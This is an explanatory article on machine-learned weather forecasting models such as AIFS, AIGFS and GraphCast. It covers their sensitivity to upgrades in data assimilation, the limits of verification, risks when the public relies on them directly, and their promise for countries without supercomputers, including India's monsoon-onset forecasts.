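ECMWF tested learned models before launching its May 2026 upgrade and found that the upgrade made them perform worse. An outside user who downloads ECMWF's analyses has to repeat those tests for each model.

NOAA will probably face the same problem. Version 1.1 of AIGFS was fine-tuned on four years of analyses from the current GFS, and GFS version 17 is likely to produce different ones. If it does, AIGFS will need training data from the new system, and at first there will be little of it.

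Public scores make such a decline easier to catch. ECMWF publishes scorecards that compare AIFS with the IFS, and the US service added its three new models to its public verification pages in June 2026 (National Weather Service, *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification*, 2026). Average scores can still hide local faults such as GraphCast's cold bias or AIFS's false rain.

Agreement between a learned forecast and a physics-based one is also less reassuring than it seems. AIFS and the IFS start from the same analysis, so an error in that analysis affects both. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* describes how data assimilation rejects measurements that contradict its short forecast, and near a hurricane this may include correct readings from a buoy. Both models would then start with the same inaccurate storm.

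Researchers have also found that learned forecasts can be sensitive to tampered observations. Data assimilation currently does much of the checking for bad data of any kind. Networks that forecast directly from observations skip that step, so they will need their own checks.

### From the model to the public

The same guide warns that a good forecast is worthless if it is not trusted. It advises forecasters not to follow model output blindly, but to question results from several sources, give less detail than the model does, state the uncertainty and avoid sudden reversals.

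Many people now get learned forecasts without a human forecaster in between. Google is building WeatherNext 3, the model of Rasp and colleagues, into Search, Maps and Gemini. Weather apps passed on automatic forecasts long before this, but far more people may now depend on a single company's model. Google's experimental site, Weather Lab, sends visitors to their national weather service for official warnings, but people who check the forecast on a phone may never see that advice.

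Several research teams have warned against relying on learned models alone for early warnings. When Lam and colleagues introduced GraphCast, they wrote that it should not be regarded as a replacement for traditional forecasting. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that HRES forecast record-breaking weather better than learned models did, and Messori and colleagues still judge physics-based models best at forecasting the magnitude of the most intense events. Results from learned ensembles have since weakened these objections for heat forecasts, but much less for wind and rain.

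Dueben and colleagues, who work at weather and research centres, want centres to adopt tools from the technology industry without losing control over key capabilities or the quality of their services. A service that replaced its own model with a company's product would have no fallback if the company changed or withdrew it.

### Forecasts for countries without supercomputers

A global physics-based forecast needs a supercomputer, which most countries can't afford, while a learned one needs only a single graphics chip and an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF gives away AIFS forecasts as soon as they are ready and also publishes the trained models, so a small weather service can download the results or run the model itself.

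The best-known use is in India, where the agriculture ministry texted forecasts of the monsoon's onset to about 38 million farmers in 2025. The forecasts came from a blend that included NeuralGCM and AIFS, and gave up to four weeks' notice. Farmers need to know when the steady rains will begin, because seed sown after a false start can die in the dry spell that follows. According to the University of Chicago team that worked on the project, the forecasts correctly predicted a long pause in the monsoon's advance that year. This evidence covers one season and comes from people involved in the work, and the number of messages sent doesn't show how many farmers changed their plans or benefited.

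Learned forecasts show some promise in the tropics. In one comparison that Messori and colleagues review, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecast extreme temperatures better than HRES in the tropics and worse at higher latitudes. In southern South America, learned forecasts of heat stress were more accurate than the American GFS up to three days ahead. Machine learning can also help where the physics-based model is weak. Over East Africa, where the IFS simulates thunderstorms poorly, a generative network turned the single HRES forecast into an ensemble with better rainfall forecasts.

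Poorer countries tend to have fewer weather stations, so they have less data for correcting a global model or noticing its errors. The models may also leave out the variables that matter most. During the humid heatwave of 2023 in South Asia, the learned models that researchers tested underestimated the highest levels of heat danger over Bangladesh. None of them predicted humidity near the ground, which largely determines whether sweating can still cool the body.
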